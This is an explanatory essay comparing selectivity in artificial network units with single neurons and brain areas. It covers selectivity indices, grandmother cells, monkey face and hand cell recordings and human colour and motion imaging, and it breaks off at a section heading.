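# Whether units in artificial neural networks specialise as biological neurons do

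## What it means for a neuron or a network unit to specialise

The brains of monkeys and people contain neurons (nerve cells) that respond much more to some sights than to others. Some cells in the monkey's temporal lobe respond mainly to faces or hands, and whole areas of the human visual cortex respond mainly to colour or movement. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind modern image recognition and language models, also consists of many simple elements joined by connections whose strengths change with training. Because the two systems share a name and a roughly similar structure, researchers have often expected single elements of a trained network to specialise as neurons do. Whether the brain evidence supports that expectation depends first on what "specialise" means, and people have used the word in at least four senses.

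### What an electrode records

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to other neurons. An experimenter can count them with a fine electrode placed beside the cell. The usual measure is the firing rate, the number of spikes per second in some window after a picture appears. The rate varies even when the same picture is shown again, so experimenters average over repeats. *From the Highest Echelons of Visual Processing to Cognition*, a textbook chapter by Kreiman, gives an example in which experimenters showed a monkey five pictures ten times each, and the same cell's spikes came at different times in each showing.

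Each visual neuron also has a receptive field, the part of the visual scene in which a stimulus changes the neuron's firing. In the retina, these fields are small and simple. The physiologist David Hubel described in a Nobel lecture the retinal cells that Stephen Kuffler had found, whose fields have a centre and a surround, one of which excites the cell while the other inhibits it.

Signals from the retina reach the primary visual cortex (V1), where many cells respond to an edge at one particular angle. The pathway for recognising objects then runs through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. IT cortex also takes direct input from V2 and V3 and sends signals back to the earlier areas. Receptive fields widen along the pathway. Kreiman gives 1.5 to 4 degrees of visual angle for cells at the back of IT cortex, and up to several tens of degrees for some nearer the front. Cells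 in IT cortex begin to spike about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes neurons in a separate area, MT, that have a preferred direction of movement.

### What a network unit computes

The matching element of an artificial network is a unit. (Machine-learning papers often call it a neuron, which begs the question.) A unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

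y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Units at the same depth form a layer, and training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right answers.

Networks for images usually apply each filter at regular steps across the whole picture, and the resulting sheet of outputs is called a channel. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, begins with 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels, as Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Many studies treat a whole channel as one unit. Gale and colleagues compare a channel to a set of V1 cells that all respond to the same angle of line at different places on the retina, so the nearest biological counterpart of a "unit" in such a study is a population of similar neurons.

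Comparisons at other levels are no closer. A face patch is a small region of monkey temporal cortex where cells that prefer faces lie close together. An ordinary fully connected layer has no such regions, because the order of its units is arbitrary. A cortical area is perhaps comparable to a layer, and Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, looked for the layer that best matched each face patch. But a layer can resemble a patch in its overall statistics while no unit in it resembles any particular cell. Similarly, when a brain scan shows a stronger signal from an area for faces, a few cells may be responding strongly or a great many slightly.

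### Putting a number on selectivity

Tuning is how the response of a neuron or unit varies across stimuli. Neuroscientists have usually assumed that it is a stable mapping from stimulus features to firing rate. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption with recordings from face cells. Selectivity is a narrower term for a larger response to one class of stimuli than to others, by a stated measure and threshold. As Kreiman points out, experimenters can find tuning only for the stimuli they show.

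The commonest measure is the selectivity index. If A is the mean response to the class of interest and B the mean response to everything else,

index = (A − B) / (A + B)

A cell that fires 20 spikes per second to faces and 5 to objects scores (20 − 5) / (20 + 5) = 0.6. A cell that responds equally to both scores 0. If the response to faces is twice the response to objects, B, the score is (2B − B) / (2B + B) = 1/3, whatever the firing rates.

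The index depends on how the response is measured. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* uses the rate above baseline, which is the cell's firing rate minus its resting rate. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes per second at rest, 30 to faces and 15 to objects. The index is 0.6 using the rates above baseline (20 and 5), but 0.33 using the raw rates. If faces raise the cell's firing above its resting rate and objects push it below, the formula can give a value above 1, which by convention is recorded as 1, so an index of 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the cell ignores objects.

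Studies also use different thresholds. Raman and Hosoya used an index of one third as the cut-off for face-selective units in their networks. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* required a statistically significant difference and a response to faces at least 30 per cent above the response to houses, which is an index of 0.13. A cell with a response of 14 to faces and 10 to houses has an index of 0.17, so it could meet the second criterion but not the first.

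Nor does the index take account of spread. Two cells can share the averages 20 and 5 although one responds much the same to every face and the other erratically. A measure from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), divides the gap between the two averages by the typical spread of responses within each class:

d′ = (μ_A − μ_B) / √((σ_A² + σ_B²) / 2)

Here μ is the mean response to a class and σ is its standard deviation. If the means are 20 and 5 and both classes have a standard deviation of 5, d′ is 3. If the standard deviation is 15, d′ falls to 1, but the index is 0.6 in both cases. If the responses follow a bell curve, an observer who labelled every response above the midpoint between the means a face would correctly identify about 93 per cent of faces when the standard deviation is 5 and 69 per cent when it is 15.

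Shi and colleagues recorded from two face patches and classed cells with a d′ of at least 0.2 as face-selective. This included 54.5 per cent of 310 cells in one patch and 51.6 per cent of 153 in the other. At a d′ of exactly 0.2, the same observer would recognise about 54 per cent of faces and mistake 46 per cent of objects for faces. A cell can therefore be labelled "face-selective" while barely distinguishing faces from objects, although many cells in the patches do far better.

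### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a neuron or unit has a preference, meaning that it responds more on average to one class than to others. The selectivity index measures this average preference, so it doesn't rule out strong responses to some things outside the class.

Exclusiveness is a stricter criterion, which requires that almost nothing outside the class produce a response. Kreiman imagines a banana neuron that fires if and only if the monkey sees a banana, and reports that cells in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex do not behave like this. Their responses are graded, stronger to some stimuli and weaker to others.

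A unit might respond only to faces and yet miss nine faces in ten. A neuron or unit is a detector if it responds only to members of a class and to nearly all of them. The test for a detector uses its hit rate (the share of the class it responds to) and its false-alarm rate (the share of everything else it responds to). Both matter because most classes are rare. If three pictures in a hundred show a face, a unit with a hit rate of 93 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent will respond to about 280 faces in 10,000 pictures and to about 680 other things. Gale and colleagues tested several selectivity measures then used on networks in this way, and found that some made units look far more selective than their hit and false-alarm rates warranted.

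The strongest claim is that a neuron or unit is necessary, meaning that the system can no longer deal with that class without it. No recording can establish this. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that activity in a brain area during a task is a correlation and does not prove that the area has a causal role. Even a cell that does detect the class may not be necessary, since many others may do the same job. According to Kreiman, damage to IT cortex on both sides impairs object recognition in monkeys, but this shows only that the area is needed, not whether any single cell in it is.

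Writers on networks often don't distinguish these claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) would say that a unit corresponds to the concept of blue if its output is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if changing the unit shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. These criteria cover detection and effect but not necessity, because a unit can influence an answer that the network would have reached without it.

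### Grandmother cells, gnostic units and the neuron doctrine

One joke combines all four claims. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told students about an imaginary neurosurgeon who found some 18,000 cells that responded only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", and from any angle. The surgeon removed them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel, who afterwards remembered the blintzes but not who had cooked them. The surgeon then moved on to grandmother cells. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to this story and defines such a cell as one that responds only to a single complex and meaningful stimulus. This is a stricter standard than the one for a face detector, because the class the cell responds to has only one member. Gross adds that a brain might hold many copies of the cell, so losing one or two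 would do no harm, and Lettvin's surgeon had to remove them all.

Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, proposed in a 1967 book that the cortex contains "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, facial expressions and places, grouped into gnostic fields. He held that single cells respond to these things but that recognition depends on the field, so destroying a field would leave a person unable to recognise that kind of thing. Gross, whose laboratory first reported cells in monkey IT cortex that respond to hands and faces, writes that knowing of Konorski's units probably primed the group to notice them. He also concludes that most face cells fail the strict test of responding to only one face, since even the most selective usually fire to a variety of faces, if more weakly.

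Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, warns against equating specialised cells with grandmother cells, because evidence against grandmother cells would not count against every kind of specialised cell. Barwich also shows that the popular term "grandmother cell" was unclear. Some writers meant a cell for one's own grandmother, others meant a cell for grandmothers in general, and nobody had settled whether a grandmother's voice should activate it. Barwich quotes Hubel, who concluded "we doubt there is such a cell" but admitted that no good alternative was available.

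Horace Barlow, a British physiologist, did more to establish the habit of studying vision one cell at a time. In 1959 Lettvin and colleagues had reported that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each respond to a different pattern in space and time. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled some initial disbelief, then described what the cells do as "feature extraction", a step that engineers were coming to see as necessary for pattern recognition by machine. Three years later Barlow set out a "neuron doctrine" for perception in five dogmas. According to Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, the first is that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, and not at anything larger or smaller. Yet Barlow rejected the grandmother cell because a percept has too many dimensions for one cell to represent, and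 proposed that a small number of "cardinal" cells represent it together.

### The argument from brains to networks

Network researchers openly adopted the idea. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a large network on unlabelled video frames and looked for a face detector inside it. Their inspiration was the "conjecture that there exist highly class-specific neurons in the human brain", and they cited a 1984 survey of monkey temporal cortex by Robert Desimone and colleagues. In 2021 OpenAI described a unit in its image model CLIP that responds to pictures of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The company compared it to a human neuron that responds to photographs, sketches and the name of the actress Halle Berry, and took the similarity as a clue to "a common mechanism of both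 synthetic and natural vision systems". According to the credits of the accompanying paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the comparison with the brain became the article's "overall framing".

Researchers have since extended the question beyond vision. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) asks whether the internal structures of Transformer language models "also mirror those of human brains". *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports moderately selective units but no grandmother cells in a network that makes predictions from tables of data.

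None of these works sets the reasoning out in full. Written as an argument, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Some single neurons in the visual cortex respond much more to one class of object than to others.
2. This selectivity is part of how the brain recognises those objects, and not a by-product.
3. A trained network resembles the visual cortex in the relevant ways: it has many simple elements in successive stages, and experience shapes their connections.
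4. Systems that are alike in these ways, and that must solve the same problem, arrive at similar internal representations, down to the single element.
5. So single units in a trained network will specialise for classes of object as neurons do.

Electrodes can establish the first premise. The second needs experiments that silence or stimulate cells.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, dispute the third. They argue that a neuron's spikes are more like a message in one of several codes than a single number, and simulating one biological neuron can take 1,000 artificial ones. This difference is real, but perhaps it doesn't undermine the analogy, which concerns only the single number that the selectivity index also derives from a neuron's spikes.

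The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and the last clause of that premise is doubtful. Networks do predict brain activity well, and *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports the usual explanation, that complex human-like tasks push different systems towards similar representations. But such studies commonly predict the brain's response from a weighted combination of many network features, which can work whether or not individual units specialise. For example, one unit might respond only to faces and another only to houses. If we replaced them with their sum and their difference, each new unit would respond to both faces and houses, but the prediction would be equally good, because any weighted combination of the original pair is also a weighted combination of the new pair.

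The nonlinear function could favour the first pair over the second because it acts on each unit separately, so it matters which quantities the units carry. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that it pushes networks somewhat towards giving each unit a single meaning, but not enough to eliminate units with several meanings.

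## Recordings from single cells: faces, hands and colour in the temporal cortex

The evidence that some neurons prefer faces or hands comes mainly from electrode recordings in the monkey's temporal lobe. The conclusions these recordings can support depend on which cells the experimenters recorded and which objects they showed, and in the early studies both were partly a matter of luck.

### The hand cell

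Charles Gross began recording from IT cortex at MIT in the 1960s, because monkeys with damage there see well but learn visual discriminations badly. He recalled in the autobiographical *Charles G. Gross* that his group at first flashed diffuse light at anaesthetised monkeys without correcting the focus of their eyes, and had to average over 100 or more flashes to find a response in about a quarter of the cells. In awake monkeys, most cells fired at anything that held the animal's attention, including a wiggling finger, a burning cotton bud and a bottle brush.

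The group then moved to Harvard, learned to fit monkeys with contact lenses, and tried again with the animals under anaesthesia. *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972) reported the full results, from 263 cells in 17 animals. The receptive fields were large, and all of them included the fovea, the centre of gaze. Many cells responded to plain slits of light. One cell did not respond to any light stimulus, but it fired vigorously when somebody waved a hand at the screen.

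The team spent the next 12 hours cutting shapes out of paper and ranked them by the response each produced. The ranking matched how closely each shape resembled, in their judgement, the shadow of a monkey's hand. They could find no simple physical property that explained the order. Fingers pointing up or sideways, as a monkey usually sees its own, produced much stronger responses than fingers pointing down.

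This was weak evidence for a hand cell, and the group treated it as weak. Three cells in the whole sample preferred hand-like shadows. At least three more responded better to complex coloured pictures, such as photographs of faces or trees, than to the standard slits, but nobody worked out which features of the pictures mattered. The group left the hand cell out of the draft of its first short report, published in *Science* in 1969, and added it only because Gross's former head of department, Lukas Teuber, urged them to. By Gross's account, nobody published an attempt to replicate the findings for the next twelve years. Gross puts this down partly to the group's odd stimuli, one of the most effective of which was a toilet brush, and partly to its sparse use of quantitative methods.

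The team also discovered colour selectivity by accident, when they tried coloured slides on another cell that had ignored the standard stimuli and found that it needed red or orange. They then compared red, green, blue and white patterns in 52 cells. Brightness could not explain the responses of 19 of these cells, and most of the 19 fired only to red. Gross and colleagues pointed out that most of the cells they had studied in detail this way were ones that white light had failed to excite, so the result does not show that a third of IT cells prefer a colour.

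### Face cells in alert monkeys

The first detailed replication came from Edmund Rolls's laboratory at Oxford, which was studying how monkeys learn to tell rewarded stimuli from unrewarded ones. Some cells responded to the faces of people in the room but not to the stimuli in the task. In *Face Neurons*, a later history of the subject, Rolls recalls wanting more evidence before publishing the finding, because Hubel and Wiesel's work on bars and edges dominated the field.

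Perrett, Rolls and Caan (1982), in *Visual Neurones Responsive to Faces in the Monkey Temporal Cortex*, recorded 497 cells in three alert monkeys, in and around the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. The monkeys licked a tube for juice when a shutter opened on one stimulus and held back, to avoid salt water, when it opened on another. Faces and other test objects appeared between these trials, so that the monkeys kept looking. At least 48 cells responded two to ten times more strongly to faces than to gratings, simple shapes or complex objects, drawn from a collection of more than 1,000.

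Most of the study went into ruling out other explanations for the cells' responses to faces. Arousal did not seem to be responsible. Electrical changes in the monkeys' skin showed that an air puffer and other unpleasant sights aroused them more than faces did, yet the cells responded to these sights weakly or not at all. Simple features such as colour and size did not seem to be responsible either. Coloured filters made almost no difference, and neither did moving the face from 20 centimetres to 2 metres away. All 21 cells tested responded as well to a face on its side or upside down as to an upright one. Turning the head into profile, however, reduced or abolished the response in about two thirds of the cells tested.

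The experimenters then covered parts of the face or showed them alone. One cell responded to a pair of eyes seen through a slit but not to the face when a bar hid the eyes. Another responded to the face with the eyes hidden but not to the eyes alone. The eyes alone excited 23 of 31 cells, the mouth region 18 of 25 and the hair 21 of 41, although most cells responded more to the whole face than to any part of it. Three of four cells responded less when the experimenters cut up a photograph of a face and rearranged the features.

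The term "face cell" therefore covered a mixed group, and "eye cell" would have been at least as accurate for some of them. Perrett and colleagues concluded that a single cell signals the presence of a face's parts or features but not whose face it is, though the cells together could carry information about identity.

### A survey of 151 cells

Neither study could show how common such cells were across IT cortex. To find out, Desimone, Albright and colleagues carried out what they believed to be the first systematic survey, reported in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque* (1984). They passed electrodes through a wide region of IT cortex 26 times in three anaesthetised, immobilised macaques.

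The experimenters tested each cell first with slits, bars and edges of different lengths and widths, in at least four orientations and in white, black and four colours. They then presented 14 solid objects. Seven were plastic models of a human head, a hand, an apple, a banana, a flower, a coiled snake and a spider. The others were a fur-covered toy monkey and six brushes in different colours, which the group included because brushes had drawn such strong responses before. If a cell responded to some objects more than others, the experimenters tried to find out why, using photographs, scrambled photographs, shadows and plain cutouts with the same outline.

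The 151 cells divided as follows.

| Result | Cells |
|---|---|
| No response to anything | 20 |
| Response too weak or inconsistent to study | 21 |
| Similar response to everything | 44 |
| Selective for shape, alone or with texture | 22 |
| Selective for colour, alone or with shape or texture | 10 |
| Selective for texture alone | 1 |
| Selective for hands | 2 |
| Selective for faces | 3 |
| Selective, but for no feature that the experimenters could identify | 28 |

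Of the 110 cells that responded well enough to study, 66 were selective. Most of these merely responded more strongly to some stimuli than to others. Of the selective cells, 61 per cent responded at least weakly to every stimulus, and most of the rest responded to the majority of stimuli.

A cell counted as colour-selective if it responded more to at least one coloured stimulus than to a white one of any brightness, which excluded cells selective only for a particular brightness. Ten cells met this criterion, and six of them responded to a simple coloured bar. The other four needed a coloured shape, a coloured texture or a combination of colours; one of these responded to a moving pattern of red and white but not to red alone. The test used only four broad colours, so it could show that a cell preferred red to green but not how finely it distinguished shades of red.

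The largest group of selective cells, which later writers mention least, contained 28 cells. Each responded to some objects and not to others, and the effective objects had nothing obvious in common. A cell might respond to a brush and a hand, for instance, but to none of the simple shapes, colours or textures that the experimenters tried. The experimenters had the impression that these cells were selective for some feature, but could not tell which. An experimenter who had to give each cell the best-fitting label from a fixed list would have called some of them hand cells.

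### What the tests on the hand cells showed

The two cells that the survey classed as hand cells had passed a long series of controls. Desimone and colleagues describe one in detail. It responded to the plastic hand, seen from the front or the back, but not to the other models. It also responded to photographs of human and monkey hands over a fourfold range of sizes.

A flat white cutout of a hand produced almost as strong a response as the model did, so outline accounted for most of the effect and colour or internal detail for a little. A photograph of the hand cut into ten pieces and rearranged, which kept the colours and much of the detail but lost the outline, produced only a small response. To test whether any set of parallel bars would do, the experimenters made cutouts like gratings, with spokes spaced like fingers and spreading from one end of a central block. These had little or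 no effect. The cell responded well to a cutout of a monkey's hand, which was smaller and had less prominent fingers, but the response vanished when the experimenters filled in the gaps between the fingers. They also moved the human cutout across the screen at different angles and in different directions. The cell responded well to every orientation, and to every direction of movement except one in which the wrist end led. The cell from 1972, by contrast, had hardly responded to fingers pointing down. The second hand cell gave similar results.

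The group allowed that the cell might be responding to the curve and spacing of the fingers rather than to hands as such, and that someone might later find a simpler feature that explained everything. They defended calling it a hand cell on the grounds that a full list of its requirements (four long curved spokes and a short one, all from one end of a central core, flesh-coloured and finely textured) came close to describing a hand. That is a reasonable defence of the label, but it doesn't show that the cell would ignore everything else a monkey sees, since the controls were mostly variations on a hand.

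Of the 151 cells, two were hand cells and three were face cells. The group therefore concluded that most IT neurons are not detectors for particular objects. They thought that a complex image at the centre of gaze probably activates most of the cells in IT cortex, and that the brain therefore represents objects by the pattern of activity over many cells. Faces, and more rarely hands, "may be an exception to this scheme". People often cite the paper for these exceptions. Le and colleagues cited it when they looked for a face detector in their network.

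### From scattered cells to a face patch

The three face cells lay far apart, with no others nearby. Desimone and colleagues knew that other researchers had found such cells in the superior temporal sulcus, so they searched there and found a small zone where face cells appeared on successive electrode passes. Of 50 cells recorded in ten passes, 17 responded strongly to the model head and weakly or not at all to the other standard stimuli.

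The 17 cells, with the three from the survey, all responded to every face tried. Removing the eyes, the snout or the colour always weakened the response, and scrambling the features almost abolished it. One cell responded only to faces in profile. It did not respond to a profile outline filled with grey, fur or the features of a front view, or to either half of the profile alone. No single line or patch of colour could explain these responses in anaesthetised monkeys, and the same was true of the responses Perrett recorded in alert ones.

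Twenty-two years later, Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006) used brain scans to aim their electrodes. In *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, they scanned monkeys to find patches of cortex where blood flow rose more for faces than for other things, then recorded from the most prominent one, the middle face patch, in two animals. The patch covers only about 16 square millimetres. It lay on the lip of the sulcus in one monkey and at the bottom in the other, so an electrode guided by an average map of the brain could easily have missed it.

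The team recorded every cell they encountered, 405 in all, and measured each one's responses to 96 pictures: 16 each of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns. Of the 310 visually responsive cells, 302 (97 per cent) were face-selective. Averaged over the cells, each of the 16 faces produced a larger response than any of the other 80 pictures. Cells responded slightly more to new faces than to ones the monkey knew well, and many also responded to monkey faces and crude cartoons.

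Two details count against calling the cells detectors. A few round objects, including a clock and an apple, produced small but reliable responses across the patch. In the 69 cells tested, the response to upright faces was also on average 2.2 times the response to the same faces upside down, whereas Perrett's group had found no such difference. Timing may partly explain the discrepancy, because some cells in the patch responded late to inverted faces, and a delay would matter less in Perrett's half-second counting window.

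### Why the proportions differ

Between 1982 and 2006, the reported share of face cells ranged from 2 to 97 per cent. Much of this variation arose because experimenters used different denominators.

| Recording | Face cells | Share of all cells recorded | Share of cells that responded well enough to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desimone and colleagues, survey | 3 | 2% of 151 | 3% of 110 |
| Perrett and colleagues, sulcus | 48 | 10% of 497 | 16% of 304 |
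| Desimone and colleagues, face zone | 17 | 34% of 50 | 100% of 17 |
| Tsao and colleagues, middle patch | 302 | 75% of 405 | 97% of 310 |

In the zone that Desimone's group found in 1984, a third of the cells preferred faces and the other 33 did not respond well to anything. If we leave out those 33, as Tsao's group left out its unresponsive cells, every remaining cell preferred faces. The two studies may have found much the same thing and reported it differently. Perrett's figure is also a minimum, because another 49 cells responded to faces but the group did not record from them for long enough, or test them enough, to classify them. Counting them all would double the share to 32 per cent of the responsive cells.

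Location accounts for most of the remaining difference. Rolls, drawing on a survey by Baylis, Rolls and Leonard (1987), reports that face cells make up about 20 per cent of the visual cells that respond to still images in some areas of the temporal cortex and 4 to 10 per cent in others. These areas are much larger than a face patch, and each can contain dense clusters of face cells separated by long stretches of other cells. An average of 10 per cent over a whole area is therefore compatible with nearly 100 per cent inside a cluster.

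Whether a cell counts as face-selective also depends on the criterion. Tsao's group, like many others, required a cell's average response to faces to be at least twice its average response to everything else, which is an index of one third. Suppose a cell gives 20 spikes per second to faces, 30 to a clock and 1 to each of the 79 other non-face pictures. Its average for non-faces is (30 + 79) / 80 = 1.4, so its index is (20 − 1.4) / (20 + 1.4) = 0.87, and it passes although it responds most to a clock. It would fail Perrett's criterion, which required the response to faces to be twice the response to each of the other stimuli. The 97 per cent also includes cells that faces inhibited, and without them the share is 90 per cent.

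Most of the cells would have passed a far stricter test, so the lenient cut-off does not explain the high share. The mean index was 0.90 in one monkey and 0.87 in the other, or ratios of about 19 to 1 and 14 to 1. Other recordings give lower values. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, electrode arrays in the middle face patch of two monkeys gave mean indices of 0.63 and 0.64, or about 4.5 to 1, although every responsive site still preferred faces to any other category. Shi and colleagues, in their 2026 recordings, classed only about half of the cells in two patches as face-selective, even with a very low threshold. Differences between patches, pictures and ways of isolating single cells probably all contribute to the lower values, and no study has varied them one at a time.

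### Too few pictures, too few cells

A cell tested with 14 objects can easily look like a specialist when it isn't one. If a cell responds to one object in ten, chosen at random, it has a 36 per cent chance (14 × 0.1 × 0.9¹³) of responding to exactly one of the 14 and a 2.5 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.9¹³) of responding only to the hand. In a sample of 151 such cells, about four would respond only to the hand, more than the number of hand cells in the 1984 survey.

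Real cells are not random in this way. The calculation shows that the first screening could not have established what the two hand cells were, though it doesn't show that they were flukes. The evidence comes from the follow-up tests, a step that many studies of selectivity omit. In those tests, the cells kept responding to different hands and stopped when the fingers merged.

Too narrow a set of stimuli can also hide selectivity. Fourteen of the shape-selective cells in the survey did not respond to any bar or slit, so Desimone and colleagues would have listed them as unresponsive if they had not also shown the brushes and plastic fruit. In the face patch, Tsao and colleagues gave extra tests to 14 cells that had not responded to any of the 96 pictures, and nine of them responded to faces in profile, faces with other expressions or monkey faces. Desimone and colleagues may likewise not have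 shown the best stimulus for some of the 44 cells in the survey that responded alike to everything. Gross and colleagues raised this possibility about their own unselective cells in 1972. It is a fair point, but it could be used to explain away any negative result, and it gives no reason to think that the missing stimulus would have been an object with a name.

The choice of cells introduces further errors. An experimenter who moves on when a cell does nothing will record mainly from responsive ones. The 1972 study had a subtler problem, because it took longer to establish that a cell was unresponsive than to get a response from a responsive one, and the experimenters sometimes lost a cell before they had finished testing it. They warned that their percentages of responsive cells were therefore probably too high.

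Even without such errors, counts this small give imprecise estimates. If the 151 cells had been a random sample of IT cortex, two hand cells would be compatible with a true share of about 0.2 to 5 per cent, and three face cells with 0.4 to 6 per cent. But the sample was not random, and because face cells cluster, 26 electrode passes can miss every cluster, as these nearly did.

### Single cells in people

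Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy to find where seizures start, and some patients agree to look at pictures while the electrodes record. Very few of these electrodes are in the face areas of the visual cortex. In 2019 Vadim Axelrod and colleagues described recordings of face-selective neurons close to one such area, the fusiform face area on the underside of the brain.

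A later study, *Face neurons in human visual cortex*, used an array of electrodes in the occipital face area, further back, and recorded whatever cells the electrodes happened to reach. Most of the visually responsive neurons responded much more strongly to faces than to objects, and did so soon after the picture appeared, which matches the monkey results. But faces with scrambled features could also drive the cells, as could objects that looked like faces. In Desimone's face zone, scrambling had nearly silenced the cells. The human area may handle an earlier stage of the analysis, at which the parts matter more than their arrangement.

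The most famous human cells are in the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the temporal lobe that is important for memory. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons there that later became known as concept cells. Gross describes one in the hippocampus that responded to pictures of a single woman in various costumes and poses, and to her written name, but not to the pictures or names of several other people the patient knew. Gross thought these neurons came closer to true grandmother cells than anything in monkey IT cortex.

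OpenAI compared its Spider-Man unit to this kind of cell. Such cells lie outside the visual cortex, and no visual feature connects a face with a written name, so they offer little support for the idea that learning to recognise images produces them.

Such a cell also probably responds to more than one thing. Suppose a patient could recognise 10,000 people, places and objects, and a cell responded to 50 of them. If the experimenters showed 100 at random, the cell would respond to none of them 61 per cent of the time and to exactly one 30 per cent of the time. So about three in four of the cells that responded at all would seem to respond to only one thing. Even a cell that responded to none of 100 randomly chosen pictures could still respond to as many as 3 per cent of the things the patient knows, or 300 things, without the result being surprising at the usual 5 per cent level.

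## Brain imaging: areas that respond to colour, motion, faces and other categories

Most of the evidence that human visual areas specialise comes from brain scans, which cover the whole visual cortex of healthy volunteers. Electrodes sample only a few hundred cells in a few animals, and surgeons seldom have a reason to implant them in a person's visual cortex. But scans measure blood flow rather than spikes, and each measurement pools activity from a very large number of neurons.

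### Blood flow and subtraction

When neurons become more active, nearby vessels widen and bring them more blood within a few seconds. Positron emission tomography (PET) measures the extra flow. The volunteer receives a short-lived radioactive tracer, usually in water, and detectors around the head count the radiation from each part of the brain. PET images are blurred, and *Mapping human visual cortex with positron emission tomography* gives their typical resolution as worse than a centimetre.

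Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no tracer. Blood that has given up its oxygen slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field. When neurons become more active, extra blood flows to them and brings more oxygen than they use, so the disturbance shrinks and the signal rises. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks commonly two or three millimetres across, and measures the signal in each one every second or two. A voxel full of cortex holds roughly 100,000 neurons or more.

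Blood flows through the whole brain all the time, so a single scan is not very informative. Experimenters therefore scan people in two conditions that ideally differ in only one respect, and subtract one image from the other. Suppose blood flow in V1, in arbitrary units, is 60 whether someone looks at a coloured pattern or the same pattern in grey, while flow in another region is 52 for colour and 50 for grey. The subtraction leaves 0 for V1 and 2 for the other region, although V1 is more active in both conditions. Some cells in V1 are selective for wavelength, but the map would not show this. It shows where colour changed the total flow in a region, which is not the same as where the brain processes colour.

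Imaging results depend on the control condition and the statistical threshold. If the coloured pattern is also brighter than the grey one, or more interesting to look at, the difference in brain response will include the effects of brightness or attention. A region whose response falls just short of the threshold is left off the map, just as a region with no response is.

### Colour and motion cells in the monkey

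The first human scans for colour and motion followed from recordings that Semir Zeki, a neurobiologist at University College London, had made in macaques. Zeki (1988) summarised the findings in *Anatomical Guides to the Functional Organization of the Visual Cortex*. In area V5, which many researchers call MT, most cells are selective for the direction of movement and none for colour. Area V4 has high concentrations of cells selective for colour or wavelength, and few selective for direction. Zeki gave the absence of colour cells in V5 almost as much weight as the presence of motion cells. Macaques see colour well, so if V5 has no cells selective for colour, another area must process it.

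Zeki (2015), in *Area V5*, recalls that Hubel and Wiesel had found mostly direction-selective cells in a comparable area of the cat's brain, but supposed that the area repeated the work of earlier areas with more refinement. They could assign it "no obvious function". Zeki based his claim that V5 specialises in motion on comparisons between areas, and the cells' preferences alone would not have established it.

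Cells within each of these areas also respond to different things. When a shape moves, many cells in V5 signal the movement of the whole shape, but about a quarter signal the movement of its separate parts, as direction-selective cells in V1 do. In V4, some cells respond to the colour a surface appears to have, even when a change of lighting alters the wavelengths it reflects, while others respond to the wavelengths themselves.

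### The scans of 1991

In *A direct demonstration of functional specialization in human visual cortex* (1991), Zeki and colleagues used PET to look for the same division in people. To test colour, they showed volunteers an abstract multicoloured display, known as a Mondrian after the painter, and then the same display in greys of equal luminance (physical brightness weighted by the eye's sensitivity). To test motion, they showed a pattern of black and white squares, either moving or still.

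*Functional Separation of Colour and Motion Centres in Human Visual Cortex* (Frackowiak, Zeki and Watson, 1993), a later account of the group's experiments, explains the design of such displays. The Mondrian's 15 squares and rectangles formed no recognisable object, to keep memory and learning from affecting the comparison. No patch was surrounded by a single colour, because that can change how the patch looks. The motion display had about 500 small black squares on white. Each experiment used three displays and six scans, in the order ABCCBA, so that any drift over the session would affect all three displays equally.

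When the team subtracted brain activity in the grey condition from activity in the colour condition, one area remained. It was on the underside of the brain, in the lingual and fusiform gyri, two neighbouring folds of cortex, and they called it V4. Subtracting activity in the still condition from activity in the moving condition left a different area, which they called V5, on the side of the brain where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. V1 and V2 were active in all four conditions.

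This was good evidence that colour and motion have their strongest effects in different parts of the human visual cortex, but weaker evidence that each part deals with only one of them. No effect of colour in V5 passed the statistical threshold, but PET would have missed a small one, and the experiment didn't test V5 with faces, textures or anything else. Calling the human areas V4 and V5 also implied that they correspond to the macaque areas with those names.

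### The dispute over V4

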